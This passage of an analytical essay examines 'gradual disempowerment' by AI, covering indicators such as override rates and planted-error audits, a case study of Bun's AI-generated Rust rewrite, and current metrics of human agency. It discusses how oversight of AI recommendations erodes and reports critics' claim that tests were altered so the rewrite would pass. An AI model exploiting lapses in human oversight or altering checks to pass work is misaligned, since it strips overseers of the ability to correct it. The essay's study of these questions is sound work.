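The concept may also cover too much. People depend on dentistry, sewers and bridges that they could not provide themselves. If every dependence counts as a slight disempowerment, nearly all of history since the first division of labour has been disempowering, and the concept explains very little about AI. Chin and colleagues point out that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but that people who can buy matches are better at lighting fires.

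A stricter rule would count a dependence only if it leaves people less able to change an outcome they care about. Dependence on matches would not count, since almost anyone can buy them from several makers. An AI system that allocates hospital beds would count if patients and doctors could once get a bad decision reversed but no longer can. This rule leaves many borderline cases, but it allows someone to say that a particular use of AI is *not* disempowering.

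### Can the indicators distinguish help from replacement?

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Most measure how much AI does, and an increase can strengthen or weaken people's influence.

| Indicator | How it could reflect a loss of influence | How it could reflect a gain or no change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of company decisions made by AI | Managers can no longer judge or reverse the decisions | Managers leave routine orders to software and spend longer on strategy |
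| Share of popular content made mainly by AI | People have little part in shaping their culture | People who could never afford a film crew make the films they want |
| Complexity of legislation | Citizens cannot tell what the law requires | The law covers more situations, and AI explains it accurately to citizens |
| Labour's share of income | Workers lose bargaining power | Workers own more capital and choose to work less |

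Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helping people from displacing them as an open research problem. Fujimoto and Benz think the same problem applies even within military AI, where they say gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition. They suggest that studies that follow the same systems over several years might detect a loss before its worst effects.

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. These measures track people's influence more closely, but override rates can still mislead. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them are wrong, and the staff catch and override 80, a rate of 8%. A year later the rate has fallen to 1.6%. The AI may have improved, so that only 20 recommendations are wrong and the staff catch 16. Or it may still get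 100 wrong, but the staff are paying less attention and catch only 16.

An employer could find out whether its staff are attentive by planting 50 recommendations that it knows to be wrong. Attentive staff would catch about 40, and inattentive staff about 8. This test would show only whether staff notice errors. They might still be afraid to report the errors, or have a manager who ignores their reports.

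Taking the AI away for a while gives a more direct measure of dependence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes an experiment in which people worked on fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This was a short-term effect on schoolbook problems, but an organisation could run a similar test on important work. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary.

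### Did the developers of Bun lose influence?

A dispute over Bun, a widely used open-source tool for running JavaScript programs, shows how hard these judgements can be. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. On 14 May 2026, Bun's developers merged a new version, written in the programming language Rust instead of Zig, into the main codebase. Anthropic's AI tool Claude Code had produced nearly all of the new version in six days.

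*Bun's Migration from Zig to Rust as a Potential Case Study* argues that the migration is gradual disempowerment on a small scale. Bun's developers once wrote the code themselves and understood it line by line. They delegated more and more of it to AI, and now supervise the AI's work mostly through automated tests and other AI agents. The code grew from about 600,000 lines to more than a million, although Rust usually needs fewer lines than Zig for the same task. Many other programs depend on Bun, including Claude Code.

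Several commenters disagreed. One thought the developers had become more powerful because they could now change software on a scale that used to be impossible. In this commenter's view, they were losing skill at reading and writing code but gaining skill at a more abstract level. Another compared the rewrite to the old habit of pasting in code from the internet without reading it carefully. A third thought the case showed fragility, because people still chose the goals and strategy but, as in modern farming, could not do the work without machines.

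Someone replied that all gradual disempowerment is empowering locally. This is a fair point about the theory, which predicts that each step will look like a success. But it also means that the success of Bun's developers can't count against the claim that they were losing influence. If both success and failure would confirm that claim, the example doesn't test it. To decide between the two views, we need another observation, such as whether the developers can still change the software in ways that the AI does not suggest.

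The rewrite seems to have worked. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI programming tools, reports that Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. It started 10% faster on Linux, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The developers relied on a test suite with a million checks, and when something went wrong they fixed the process that generated the code instead of editing the code by hand. At Anthropic's normal prices, the AI's work would have cost about $165,000.

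Techzine reports that critics accuse the developers of changing some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and say users are finding errors that the Zig version did not have. The developers say that the existing tests pass on every supported platform and that several old memory faults are gone. These reports concern the software's quality, which is a separate question from who can influence it, because even a flawless program could be one that nobody can redirect.

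Some obvious indicators are misleading here too. The Rust code contains more than 13,000 operations marked "unsafe", meaning that the language cannot guarantee they handle memory correctly, while a comparable tool for another language has 73. But the same operations were already unsafe in Zig, which didn't mark them. The labels make them easier to find and fix, so the high count partly reflects an improvement.

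Asking the four questions separately gives a more useful answer than asking whether Bun is a case of disempowerment:

- **Whose influence?** Bun's own developers chose the rewrite and seem to have gained from it. Volunteers outside the company, who cannot use as much AI, may find a million lines of generated code harder to contribute to.
- **Over what?** The developers have less influence over individual lines of code, but they still decide what the software should do.
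- **How much?** The number of lines suggests that the code has become harder for people to read. It doesn't show how much harder it has become to change, because the developers make their changes through AI.
- **How recoverably?** The old version is still available, and the developers could return to it. That will become more expensive as they add features that exist only in Rust.

Recovery also depends on who controls the AI. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely describes meeting Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, when Fable, the model used for the rewrite, was unavailable because of US export controls. People who depend on one AI system can therefore lose access to it through a decision they had no part in, although Bun's developers may have had other models they could use to maintain it. Timing the developers as they repair a serious fault without AI would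 reveal more about their dependence than counting lines of code.

On this evidence, Bun is a good example of growing dependence, but it does little to show that the people who made the decision lost influence. The case for disempowerment is stronger for outside contributors, though nobody has measured what they lost.

### Which indicators exist now?

Moon and Boudreaux say that there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human agency, but there are several partial ones. Governments publish labour's share of income every quarter, and Deezer reports how much AI-generated music it receives and how often people play it. *Who's in Charge?* tracked signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude for about a year, though only at one company.

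The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, and presents them as a way to monitor gradual disempowerment. But the indicators measure only AI's influence. People's influence can rise at the same time, as when doctors use AI to treat patients they could not have helped before, so a higher number on the site would not by itself show that people had lost influence.

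There is much less information on whether people can still overrule AI. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses global AI adoption figures, which differ in their sources and definitions. People's ability to override AI systems is central to its theory, but its dataset doesn't measure this directly. The paper suggests that future research could count trained auditors, appeal mechanisms and documented override procedures to test whether human responsibility is real or only symbolic.

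RAND is also developing "agency audits", which would assess how a new AI model affects human decision-making in the places that use it. Developers already test new models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but have no comparable test for effects on human decision-making.

Some of these measures would be easy to satisfy on paper. For example, a company can write an override procedure and never use it. It would be harder to fake figures on how many people appealed against an AI system's decision, how many succeeded and how long it took, especially if an outside auditor submitted some of the appeals.
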